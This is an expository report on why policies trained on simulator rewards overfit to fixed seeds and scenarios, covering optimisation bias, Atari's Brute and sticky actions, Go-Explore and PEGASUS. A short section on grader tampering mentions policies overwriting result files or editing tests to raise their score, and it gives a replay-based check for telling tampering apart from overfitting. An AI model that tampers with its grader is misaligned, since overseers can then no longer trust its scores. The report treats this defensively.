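# Overfitting to fixed seeds and scenarios in simulator-based rewards

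## Rewards computed by a simulator, and three ways they mislead

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for its actions, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-reward actions more likely. The reward often comes from a simulator, a second program that stands in for the real task, because practice on real robots, roads or customers is slow, expensive or dangerous. If the simulator's situations are few, narrow in range, or wrong in some consistent way, the trained program can score well in the simulator and do badly elsewhere. Researchers usually call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data as well as the pattern.

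### Policies, scenarios and seeds

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a program uses to choose its next action from what it observes. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is its total reward, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. A scenario is everything the simulator fixes or draws at random for one episode, such as the floor plan, the starting position, the friction under the wheels, and the moment a pedestrian steps out.

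*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "context" for a slightly narrower idea. It is a seed, an identifier or a list of parameters that selects a level or task and stays constant until the episode ends. This excludes chance events during the episode, because nobody controls those in the real world. But a simulator can replay them, so the wider term is more useful here.

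Computers produce "random" events by running a fixed formula from a starting number. In a simulator, that number is the environment seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence of random numbers. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) bases its analysis on this fact. For a large class of problems, one can draw all of an episode's random numbers in advance, and the episode then depends only on the policy. With the same seed, a new policy visits different states but gets the same random numbers, so a learner that trains on that seed thousands of times can adapt to those particular numbers.

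In Gymnasium, a widely used software library for such environments, a programmer can pass a seed to the function that starts each episode. If the seed is omitted, the stream of random numbers continues and every episode differs, while passing the same seed each time restarts the stream at the same point. *Driver Dojo* (2022), a benchmark for self-driving policies, uses one environment seed to start a master generator, which after every reset generates one seed for the street map and another for the traffic. The user can cap how many maps and traffic situations the training cycles through. Both caps also affect which seeds are generated, so an experiment that changes the number of maps or traffic situations also changes their content. For example, a hundred maps with one traffic situation each are different maps from the hundred generated with two situations each.

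The learner has its own seed, which sets the network's initial weights, the random choices among actions and the order of the training data. Retraining with a different learner seed shows whether a result depended on a lucky run, and testing the policy with a different environment seed shows whether it performs well on other random draws. Many programs set everything with one global seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows why this is a problem, using the example of two networks of different sizes. The networks use different quantities of random numbers when they initialise, so they then face different environments even though both runs are labelled "seed 0".

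*TANDEM* (2026), a paper on training several agents together, separates training and evaluation seeds with unusual care. It trains on environment seeds from 301 upward, which give roughly 12,000 distinct worlds over 1,000 episodes in 12 parallel copies of the environment. Every reported number comes from seeds 201 to 300, which are not used in training. It trains one policy per method, always with learner seed 42, so the comparisons cover 100 unseen worlds but only one learner seed. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains language-model agents on simulated shopping and household tasks, sets the environment seed to 0 for training and adds 1,000 for validation. Its main results also come from one training run each.

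### The training score and its error

Suppose the reward comes from $n$ fixed scenarios $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, and write $R(\pi, \xi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in scenario $\xi$. The training score is the mean return over the fixed set,

$$\hat R_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\pi, \xi_i),$$

and the expected return $R_P(\pi)$ is the mean over the whole distribution $P$ from which the scenarios came. In use, the policy meets some other distribution $Q$, and it meets it in reality, where its average return is $R_{\text{real}}(\pi)$. Adding and subtracting the intermediate quantities gives an identity:

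$$\hat R_n(\pi) - R_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \underbrace{\hat R_n(\pi) - R_P(\pi)}_{\text{memorised draws}} + \underbrace{R_P(\pi) - R_Q(\pi)}_{\text{narrow scenarios}} + \underbrace{R_Q(\pi) - R_{\text{real}}(\pi)}_{\text{simulator quirks}}$$

Here $R_Q$ is still a simulated quantity: the return the simulator would report if someone fed it the situations that occur in use.

In an invented example, a delivery robot scores 95 on the 20 simulated office floors used to train it, 84 on fresh floors from the same generator, 70 on simulated hospital floors and 61 in an actual hospital, where the wheels slip in a way the simulator doesn't model. Of the 34-point drop, 11 points come from memorising the training floors, 14 from training only on offices and 9 from the unmodelled wheel slip. Any check that changes only the seed, such as a test on fresh office floors, would reveal only the loss from memorisation.

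Wang and colleagues make a similar division between "intrinsic" error, from the finite number of episodes, and "external" error, from a changed environment. They take absolute values, which gives an upper bound on the total. If the signs are kept, the terms add up exactly to the total and can cancel, so a simulator that is harsher than reality may hide a good deal of overfitting. Which category an error falls into depends on what one counts as the distribution. Wang and colleagues class the error in an experiment on video-game levels as mostly external, although the training and test levels came from one generator with the same settings. Under the identity above, the same experiment measures memorised draws.

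More seeds reduce only the memorised-draws term. For a policy chosen in advance, the error of an average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. In Wang and colleagues' version of the bound, if returns span a range of width $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the training score lies within $c\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ of the expected return. At 95% confidence that is about 14% of the range for 100 scenarios and 1.4% for 10,000. Neither $R_P - R_Q$ nor $R_Q - R_{\text{real}}$ contains $n$. Retraining on more scenarios yields a different policy, which may make those two terms larger or smaller, but no number of seeds drives them to zero; for example, sampling more office floors never adds a hospital to the training scenarios.

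How much reward an agent loses in a changed environment depends heavily on what has changed. Wang and colleagues used an artificial control problem with 128-step episodes and disturbed either the starting state or the rule that produces each next state. As they raised the disturbance from 1 to 1,000, the gap between training and test reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 when only the starting state changed. When the transition rule changed, the gap grew from 11 to 73,300 because the error entered again at every step. The magnitudes apply only to this toy system, but the accumulation is general and also occurs in a simulator with faulty dynamics.

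*CausalSim* (2022) describes a simulator quirk in video streaming, where a policy picks the quality of each piece of video and the simulator replays recorded network conditions. Two of the simulators it compares assume that the bandwidth would have been the same whatever quality the policy had picked. The recordings came from a cautious policy that tended to pick low bitrates, so these simulators underestimated the rate the network would deliver for higher ones. More recordings of the same kind would have led to the same error. Policies trained in these simulators learned to avoid high quality, and used about 200 kilobits per second less of the network than policies trained directly in the target environment. The target environment was itself synthetic, which allowed a clean comparison.

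A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits the damage from such errors. In the version that *CyberWorld* (2026) applies to simulators for network defence, the simulated and real values of any one policy differ by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the simulator's error in predicting each next step, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the highest possible return is 100, and an error of one part in a thousand per step allows a discrepancy of almost 20. This is a worst case and typical errors are presumably much smaller. Still, the only way to lower the bound for a given task is to build a more accurate simulator.

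### Why the best score is too high

The $1/\sqrt n$ rule holds for a policy chosen before anyone looks at the scenarios. Training instead selects a policy for its high score on those scenarios, and part of that score is luck.

The proof takes two lines. Whatever the scenarios, the highest training score is at least as high as the training score of any particular policy $\pi'$. Averaging over all the ways the scenarios could have come out, the expected highest score is at least $R_P(\pi')$; and since this holds for every $\pi'$, it holds for the best one:

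$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat R_n(\pi)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\pi R_P(\pi).$$

The difference between the two sides is the optimisation bias. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) defines it this way and uses a related estimate to decide when to stop training robot controllers. The paper also shows that the expected highest score never rises as scenarios are added. A policy's average score over $n+1$ scenarios equals the mean of its $n+1$ averages that each leave one scenario out, and no single policy can achieve a higher mean than choosing the best policy separately for each of those averages.

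They attribute the bias to an optimiser that exploits the simulator's modelling errors. However, the formula only compares a sample of simulated worlds with the distribution it was drawn from. If the real robot lies outside that distribution, the bias can be zero even when the policy fails on the robot.

The result predates its use in robotics. Smith and Winkler described it in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse", which affects people who choose among projects by estimated value, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) connects it with overfitting in machine learning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves a version for rankings of AI models, in which the best of two or more identically distributed scores overstates the typical score whenever the scores have any variance.

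Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus. The policy is a single number, the extension of the spring, and the aim is to keep the shot as low as possible without knowing the planet. In a simplified version of their example, the two planets are equally likely, and each has one extension at which the height is zero. These two extensions are one unit apart, and the height is the squared distance from the right one for the planet. The best extension is halfway between them, with an average height of 1/4. Someone who tunes the spring to $n$ randomly sampled planets gets, on average, a height of $1/4 - 1/(4n)$ on the sample and $1/4 + 1/(4n)$ in the long run. With one sample, the height is 0 on that sample and averages 1/2 in the long run.

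The tuned policy there looks better than the best achievable result by $1/(4n)$, which is the optimisation bias, but is actually worse than it by another $1/(4n)$. For the policy that training selects, the memorised-draws term is on average the sum of these two gaps. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments in randomised experiments, separates the same three quantities (it calls them the global winner's curse, regret and the selected winner's curse) and shows that the best statistical correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

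Now take 1,000 policies that are all equally good, and let each one's return vary from scenario to scenario with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$. Averaging over $n$ scenarios leaves noise of $s/\sqrt n$ in each training score. The remaining question is how far the largest of 1,000 normal draws lies above their mean. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula $(0.2069 \ln\ln N + 0.942)^4$ for the largest of $N$ draws, which comes to 3.24 standard deviations for $N = 1{,}000$. The winner therefore looks better than it is by $3.24\,s/\sqrt{10}$, or about $1.02s$, with 10 scenarios, and by about $0.10s$ with 1,000. All of that is illusion, since the policies are identical in quality. The same arithmetic for other numbers of policies gives:

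| Equally good policies | 10 scenarios | 100 scenarios | 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49s | 0.15s | 0.05s |
| 1,000 | 1.02s | 0.32s | 0.10s |
| 1,000,000 | 1.54s | 0.49s | 0.15s |

Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million raises the overstatement by only half. Useful bounds on the number of scenarios are possible because this growth is so slow, and the section on PEGASUS covers them.

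The winning policy's score is most inflated when the candidates are equally good, because a clearly better policy needs little luck to win. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three alternatives. When the true values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 of the noise's standard deviation. The excess falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart.

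Assuming independent noise also overstates the bias. Policies tested on the same scenarios share much of their error, because an easy scenario is easy for most of them. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good alternatives, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the alternative with the higher estimate looks too good on average. If the errors are identical, that figure falls to 50% and the bias disappears.

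These two reassurances are weaker for a learning algorithm, because it adjusts hundreds of thousands of weights in whatever direction raises the score instead of picking a policy from a list. The number of policies it can reach is enormous and hard to count. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between training and test reward in their artificial problem for policy networks of different sizes, averaging over 100 trials at each size. The gap was 0.20 with 66,000 weights, 0.18 with 131,000 and 0.42 with 1.1 million. It dipped slightly at the second size, but the largest network had about twice the gap of the smallest.

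### Tampering with the grader

A policy can also get a high score by tampering with the grader, for example by overwriting the file that holds the result or editing the tests that check its work. Tampering is outside the subject of this report. In all the failures described above, the simulator's code runs as written, and the score correctly reflects what the policy did in those scenarios. Replaying the policy's actions in a clean copy of the simulator, with the same seeds and with the grading code out of the policy's reach, can distinguish the two. A high score that comes from overfitting or from a bug in the simulated physics will recur, while one that comes from tampering will disappear. Restricting what the policy can read and write addresses tampering, but it does not stop a policy from memorizing 20 office floors.

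## Atari games that always start and respond the same way

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced in 2013, lets a program play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, an early home console. It runs them on Stella, software that imitates the console. The program sends joystick actions and gets back the screen image and, as its reward, the points scored.

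The Atari console had no source of random numbers, so a game's next state followed from its current state and the joystick input. The start could still vary. According to *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), a reset can leave different values in the timers and memory, and the Stella emulator fills the memory at random from a seed based on the system clock. The original ALE removed this variation because its code guaranteed a single starting configuration, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). In almost all games, the same actions produced the same playthrough every time.

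Training on such a game means training on one scenario. Testing the policy again in the same game cannot reveal overfitting, because a memorised sequence of actions earns the same score each time. In the identity from the previous section, the distribution $P$ contains only one scenario, so the memorised-draws term is zero and the narrow-scenarios term accounts for the whole loss. This loss appears only when something changes, such as a button press that arrives a frame late.

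A deterministic game can still look random to the player. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same each time the player clears a group of opponents, but the next group differs. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) points out that the last four frames, the only input many learning programs receive, aren't enough to predict the next group. A program that keeps a full record of its own actions doesn't have this problem.

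### The Brute

An open-loop policy plays a stored sequence of actions and ignores the screen. Some of the ALE's creators wrote an algorithm called the Brute to show how far such memorisation could go. They described it briefly in 2015, and Machado and colleagues describe it in full.

The Brute builds a tree of histories. The root is the start of the game, and every other node represents the actions and screens up to that point. Each node has a branch for every joystick action. Since the game is deterministic, a branch always leads to the same next screen and the same points, so the Brute has to try it only once.

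When a game ends, the Brute walks back from the last node to the root and updates the value of each action it took:

$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

Here $r(h,a)$ is the number of points that action $a$ earns after history $h$, and $h'$ is the resulting history. Untried actions count as minus infinity, and the value after the end of the game is zero. So $\hat q(h,a)$ is the most points that any recorded continuation has earned from there. It can't overstate what is achievable, because the Brute can collect those points again by repeating the same actions.

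In the next game, the Brute follows the path with the highest value but occasionally takes a random action, less often at nodes it has visited many times. Suppose its best game so far scored 200 points, and a random action halfway through a replay leads to a score of 350. The update raises the values along the first half, which the two games share, and the Brute follows the 350-point path in the next game.

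The tree covers a tiny fraction of the possible action sequences. A five-minute game in Machado and colleagues' set-up has 3,600 decisions with 18 actions each, which allows more than $10^{4500}$ sequences. They say the method succeeds because, in most Atari games, a single action rarely matters much but sticking to a goal does. Varying one promising path slightly is therefore a reasonable way to search.

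### Results with and without noise

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two ordinary learners on five games. DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the last four frames. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST estimates it with a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured blobs. Each program trained for 50 million frames and chose an action every fifth frame. Its score was the average over its last 100 training games. The published figures average these scores over 24 runs for the Brute and Sarsa(λ), and over five for DQN, which needs more computation.

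They then repeated the training with "sticky actions", where on every frame the game had a 0.25 probability of executing the previous action again instead of the new one.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, deterministic | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
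| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lost to it on the other three games, and it hardly scored at all on Freeway. The 2015 paper, which used a different evaluation protocol, had reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

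With noise, the Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders. DQN lost 11% on Asterix and gained 2% on Space Invaders, while Sarsa lost 18% and 19% on those two games. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's scores fell substantially, which slightly understates Sarsa's losses.

The Brute's low scores come from retraining under noise, so they reflect a failure of its learning method and do not measure how a sequence memorised in the game without noise would perform in the noisy one. A late action usually leads to a different screen, which the Brute stores as a new node, so it rarely returns to a history it knows. Its values also stop being safe lower bounds, because a branch that got lucky on its only try keeps a high value until the Brute tries it again. This is a small-scale case of the optimisation bias described in the previous section.

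In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone tested finished policies, using networks evolved on 61 games. Machado and colleagues recount that networks evolved in deterministic games did significantly worse under several mild forms of noise. Networks evolved with some noise scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when conditions changed.

### Sticky actions frame by frame

Suppose a program has been moving left and now chooses "right" for the next five frames. On the first frame the game moves right with probability 0.75 and left with probability 0.25. If it moved left, the same draw happens on the second frame, and so on. Once the game has moved right, repeating the previous action also means moving right, so the delay is over. The probability of a delay of exactly $k$ frames is

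$$\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma), \qquad \varsigma = 0.25,$$

(Machado and colleagues print this with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped.) The new action starts at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. It misses all five frames about once in a thousand cases. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds.

These delays are a minor problem for a policy that observes the screen. They accumulate over a memorised sequence, which cannot correct for them. If the sequence changes action 50 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is below one in a million, although a late action does not always ruin a game.

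The value 0.25 was chosen because it was the highest setting at which human play-testers noticed no lag, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the ALE's current documentation.

Sticky actions add noise only through the player's own actions, so *STORI* (2025), a benchmark of environments with different kinds of randomness, classes them separately. They don't change a maze's layout, for example. The section on CoinRun and Procgen discusses whether injected noise stops a policy from memorising whole levels.

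### Other ways to add noise

Researchers had already tried several remedies before sticky actions, and Machado and colleagues compare them.

| Method | What varies | Deterministic after the start? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random no-ops | Number of idle steps at the start, usually 0 to 30 | Yes | No effect in some games, such as Freeway |
| Human starts | Starting point, taken from a person's recorded play | Yes | Scores from different starts are not comparable |
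| Random action noise | Some actions give way to random ones | No | One wrong move can cost a life |
| Random frame skips | Number of frames each action lasts | No | Every action still takes effect instantly |
| Sticky actions | Delay before a new action takes effect | No | Can lower the scores of ordinary learners |

Idle steps defeat a single stored sequence because most Atari games run on a timer, so enemies and hazards are in different places when play begins. But 0 to 30 idle steps give only 31 possible starts, and a memorising program can store a sequence for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with random idle steps and with human starts.

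Both of those methods also still allow tricks that depend on exact timing. Machado and colleagues give the example of a bug in Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, that a program can exploit with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. They learned of the bug from another researcher, Ziyu Wang, and report no scores for it. Under sticky actions, a trick that needs five changes of action on exact frames would work in only about 24% of attempts.

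Random action noise is also a problem in Q\*bert, because a single random hop near the edge sends the character off the pyramid. With sticky actions, a program can choose to do nothing before the character lands, and the old move will probably have stopped in time. Under a fixed random delay, the old move would continue until the delay ran out, whatever the program chose.

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, a software package for such experiments, found that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of two ordinary learners as well, DQN and a stronger successor called Rainbow. Rainbow still outscored DQN, and its score on Space Invaders seemed to improve. The published versions of the four agents in the package had all run without sticky actions, so their scores are not directly comparable with later scores obtained with them.

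### Go-Explore: search without noise, then train with it

Determinism can also be useful. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argued in *Go-Explore* that a program should first exploit it to find a solution and then learn to cope with noise. Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Ordinary learning programs rarely reach a reward in this game, and random exploration tends to divert them on the way back to a promising place.

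Go-Explore first builds an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 greyscale image with a handful of brightness levels, and treats screens that then look alike as one place. It picks a place from the archive, restores the emulator to that place's saved state, takes up to 100 mostly repetitive random actions, and saves any new place or better route. This phase uses no neural network and produces open-loop action sequences, much like the Brute's. Restoring saved states instead of replaying the actions that led to them cut the simulation needed by at least a factor of ten.

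In the second phase, a neural network learns from these sequences under both random no-ops and sticky actions. Training starts near the end of a successful sequence. Each time the network does at least as well as the sequence from that point, the starting point moves back a little, until the network can play the whole game. This worked in 40% of attempts when the network learned from a single sequence, and in all five attempts when it learned from ten at once.

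The action sequences scored 57,439 on average in the deterministic game. The final networks averaged 43,763 under noise, compared with 34,900 for human experts and about 11,500 for the best earlier method. To guard against optimisation bias, Ecoffet and colleagues chose the best saved version of each network by its test score, then tested that version again and reported only the second result.

The search also found a bug known as the "treasure room curse", which keeps the player in a room where valuable gems never stop appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the highest-scoring sequence used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these sequences by hand before the second phase, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise would have eliminated the exploit.

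The first announcement of Go-Explore started a debate about whether resetting the game was fair, since most competing algorithms had been trained with noise throughout. The answer depends on the task. If a simulator is available and only the final policy has to be reliable, there is little reason to forbid resets during the search. If the program must learn in the real world, it cannot restore a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues also acknowledge that in a game like poker, no sequence of actions reliably leads back to a hand with two aces.

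*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that works without resets. A trained policy travels back to the chosen place instead, and it copes with noise from the beginning. Given hints about the player's position and the room, this version scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, while the two-phase method with similar hints scored 1,731,645. The gap suggests that resetting the simulator can raise scores a lot, although the methods also differ in other ways and the slower version, without resets, was still improving when training stopped.

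### What Atari experiments do now

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that some programs beat the human reference score after about two hours of play, and that many researchers regard the Atari benchmark as saturated. He argues that its value now lies in studying how algorithms learn.

The protocol still varies. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists two standard families of games. Games with names ending in "v5" use sticky actions with probability 0.25, while the "NoFrameskip-v4" family, which the page calls the most popular, has them off. A name ending in "v5" doesn't guarantee sticky actions, though. EnvPool's *Atari* documentation describes games with the same ending that by default have no sticky actions and up to 30 no-ops. *ANO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, runs its games through EnvPool with 30 no-ops,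 so unless it changed the default, its agents trained in games that are deterministic after the start. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combines no-ops with sticky actions at probability 0.25.

Another option is to train without noise and test with it. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) evolved its policies in a fully deterministic game, then retested the final ones with sticky actions to check for memorisation.

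Tests of models that read images and text also vary in how much randomness they include. *VS-Bench* (2025) has models play Pong with sticky actions and a random number of idle steps at the start. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) turns sticky actions off to remove randomness and gives each model ten 30-second runs per game. Memorisation is less of a concern there because the models do not train on the games during the test. If someone used the same set-up to compute a training reward, a model could earn a high score with one memorised sequence of actions per game.

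## PEGASUS: fixing the random numbers on purpose

Reusing the same random draws also has advantages. Ng and Jordan (2000) proposed a training method that relies on this reuse, *PEGASUS* (Policy Evaluation-of-Goodness And Search Using Scenarios). It draws a simulator's random numbers once, before training, and scores every candidate policy on them. PEGASUS uses many scenarios, unlike a deterministic Atari game, which offers only one. Ng and Jordan proved bounds on how many scenarios are needed to make the training score trustworthy.

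### Turning a random simulator into a fixed function

Most simulators produce a random event in two steps. They draw a number from a random number generator, then compute the next state from that number, the current state and the action. Suppose a robot's wheels slip 30% of the time. The simulator draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the wheels slip if $u$ is below 0.3. Once $u$ is known, nothing random remains:

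$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $g$ is an ordinary deterministic function. A typical simulator draws $u_t$ internally, whereas PEGASUS needs one that accepts $u_t$ as an input. The method then has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers for all the time steps.
2. Run a policy through all $n$ scenarios and average the returns. This is the training score $\hat R_n(\pi)$.
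3. Change the policy, score it on the same $n$ scenarios, and continue until the score stops rising.

Ng explained the idea in a Stanford lecture (transcript on Amara). Each list of random numbers might represent one pattern of wind gusts around a helicopter, and every policy flies the helicopter through the same 100 patterns. A student asked whether this assumes a deterministic simulator. It doesn't, because the policy still has to cope with 100 different wind patterns.

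Fixing the patterns makes it easier to search for a better policy, though Ng agreed with another student that 100 fixed patterns estimate any one policy's score no better than 100 fresh ones. With fresh patterns, the same policy gets a different score each time, so after a small change to the policy it is hard to tell whether a higher score came from the change or from calmer wind. Fixing the patterns makes the score a deterministic function of the policy's weights, which standard hill-climbing methods can maximise.

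### Comparing policies on the same draws

Simulation researchers knew this trick long before PEGASUS, under the name of common random numbers. Suppose the returns $X$ and $Y$ of two policies each have standard deviation $s$ across scenarios, and their correlation is $r$. The general formula for the variance of a difference, which Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Common Random Numbers*, take as their starting point, then becomes

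$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r).$$

With $s = 10$, the variance is 200 if each policy gets its own draws ($r = 0$) and 20 if the policies share draws and $r = 0.9$. For a one-point difference to equal two standard errors, an experimenter would need 800 scenarios per policy with separate draws, but only 80 with shared ones.

Sharing draws also reduces the optimisation bias, because part of the estimation error is then the same for every candidate. If every pair of policies has correlation $r$, the overstatement of the winner's value is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. For 1,000 equally good policies and 10 scenarios, a correlation of 0.9 lowers it from $1.02s$ to $0.32s$.

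This works only when the policies' returns are positively correlated. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (1979) describes a typical inventory model in which shared draws made the returns of competing policies negatively correlated, so the comparison was noisier than with separate draws. With $r = -0.5$, the variance in the example above would be 300.

The correlation can also disappear when one policy causes the simulator to draw more random numbers than the other. If braking makes a driving simulator draw one extra number, every later event gets a different number than it otherwise would, and the two policies soon encounter unrelated traffic despite sharing a seed. Using a separate stream of numbers for each source of randomness reduces the problem. PEGASUS avoids it by assigning each number to a time step in advance.

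### A bicycle and a helicopter

Ng and Jordan tested the method on Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle simulator. The rider had to reach a goal one kilometre away by turning the handlebars and leaning, with random noise in the lean. The policy computed each of these two actions from 15 hand-picked features of the state, so it had 30 weights. They trained the policy on 30 scenarios and gave extra reward for progress towards the goal.

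They trained ten policies this way and tested each on 50 new rides. The policies' median distances ridden to reach the goal were between 0.995 and 1.07 kilometres (the goal had some width, so a ride could be slightly shorter than a kilometre). Randløv and Alstrøm's learner had typically ridden about seven kilometres to reach a goal the same distance away. The results on the new rides showed little sign that the policies had memorised the random draws used in training.

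The helicopter was a harder test because the policy had to work outside the simulator. *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) used a Yamaha R-50, a 3.6-metre unmanned helicopter worth about $70,000. A human pilot flew it for several minutes while instruments recorded the four control inputs and 12 measurements of its position and motion. The researchers fitted a stochastic model of the dynamics to 339 seconds of this data and kept another 140 seconds to test it.

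The policy was a small neural network with hand-chosen connections, so that each control responded only to the measurements relevant to it. The reward penalised drifting, speed and abrupt control movements. Each policy's score came from 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds. At 50 decisions per second, that is 52,500 decisions per score, and the work was spread over several computers.

On its first real flight, the learned policy kept the helicopter stable and hovered more steadily than a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed for that model. A version with more weights then flew three manoeuvres from the most difficult class of a model-helicopter competition. An earlier controller, designed with a different method, had flown this helicopter in simulation but not in reality.

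Thirty scenarios were enough here partly because Ng and colleagues also tested the model itself, comparing its predictions with held-out flight data over several seconds as well as one step ahead. They worried that the model might miss correlations in the noise, in which case the real helicopter would vary far more than the simulated one, and all 30 scenarios would share that flaw. Bagnell and Schneider also flew a helicopter with a learned controller. Their paper, *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods* (2001), built on earlier findings that averaging the reward over uncertainty about the model produces safer controllers.

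Ng and colleagues also report that a search with freshly drawn random numbers failed to learn any reasonable controller. This is the best direct evidence for fixing the draws, but it concerns the search methods they used. Many modern algorithms estimate a direction of improvement from fresh episodes at every update and average out the noise over many small steps. Fixed draws also don't guarantee an easy search. Wang and colleagues fixed the noise in their artificial control problem and knew the simulator's equations, so they could optimise the policy's weights directly. Training was still unstable, and different learning rates led to different solutions.

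### How many scenarios a list of policies needs

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and there are $K$ policies to choose from. The first section's error bound for a single policy chosen in advance, a form of Hoeffding's inequality, can be rearranged to limit the probability of an error larger than $e$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_n(\pi) - R_P(\pi)| > e\big) \le 2\exp(-2ne^2).$$

The probability that at least one of the $K$ scores is off by more than $e$ is at most the sum of the $K$ separate probabilities, or $2K\exp(-2ne^2)$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

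$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2e^2}.$$

With that many scenarios, all $K$ training scores are within $e$ of the true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. The highest-scoring policy is then at most $2e$ worse than the best one on the list, because its score can be up to $e$ too high and the best policy's up to $e$ too low. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) had proved a bound of this form for a related method.

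For $e = \delta = 0.05$ the formula gives:

| Policies to choose from | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 |
| All settings of 30 32-bit weights | about 134,000 |
| All settings of 50,000 32-bit weights | about 222 million |

Going from one policy to a million increases the figures in the table less than fivefold, because $K$ appears only inside a logarithm. The tolerance $e$ has a much larger effect, since tightening it from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies every figure by 25.

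The figure for a million policies is close to what the worst case requires. Suppose each policy's return is an independent coin flip, 0 or 1. With 3,501 scenarios, the arithmetic of the first section shows that the winner among a million such policies looks better than it is by about 0.04 on average, while the bound guarantees at most 0.05. So the inequality is fairly tight, and the problem in the last two rows comes from how $K$ counts policies.

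### Why the count is too high for networks

A network with 50,000 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{1{,}600{,}000}$ possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 1.1 million, which is where the figure of 222 million scenarios comes from. In practice, far fewer can be enough. A policy of about 50,000 parameters, described in the section on simulated driving, generalised from 10,000 scenes, and the bicycle policy worked with 30 scenarios instead of 134,000.

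One reason is that the count treats every setting as a separate chance to get lucky. Changing the last bit of one weight hardly changes what the policy does, so both versions get lucky on the same scenarios, but the sum of $K$ probabilities counts that luck twice. For a network, this double counting happens a huge number of times. Training also starts from one point and moves in small steps towards higher reward, so it reaches only a small part of the possible settings, while the formula includes even those that no training run would ever produce.

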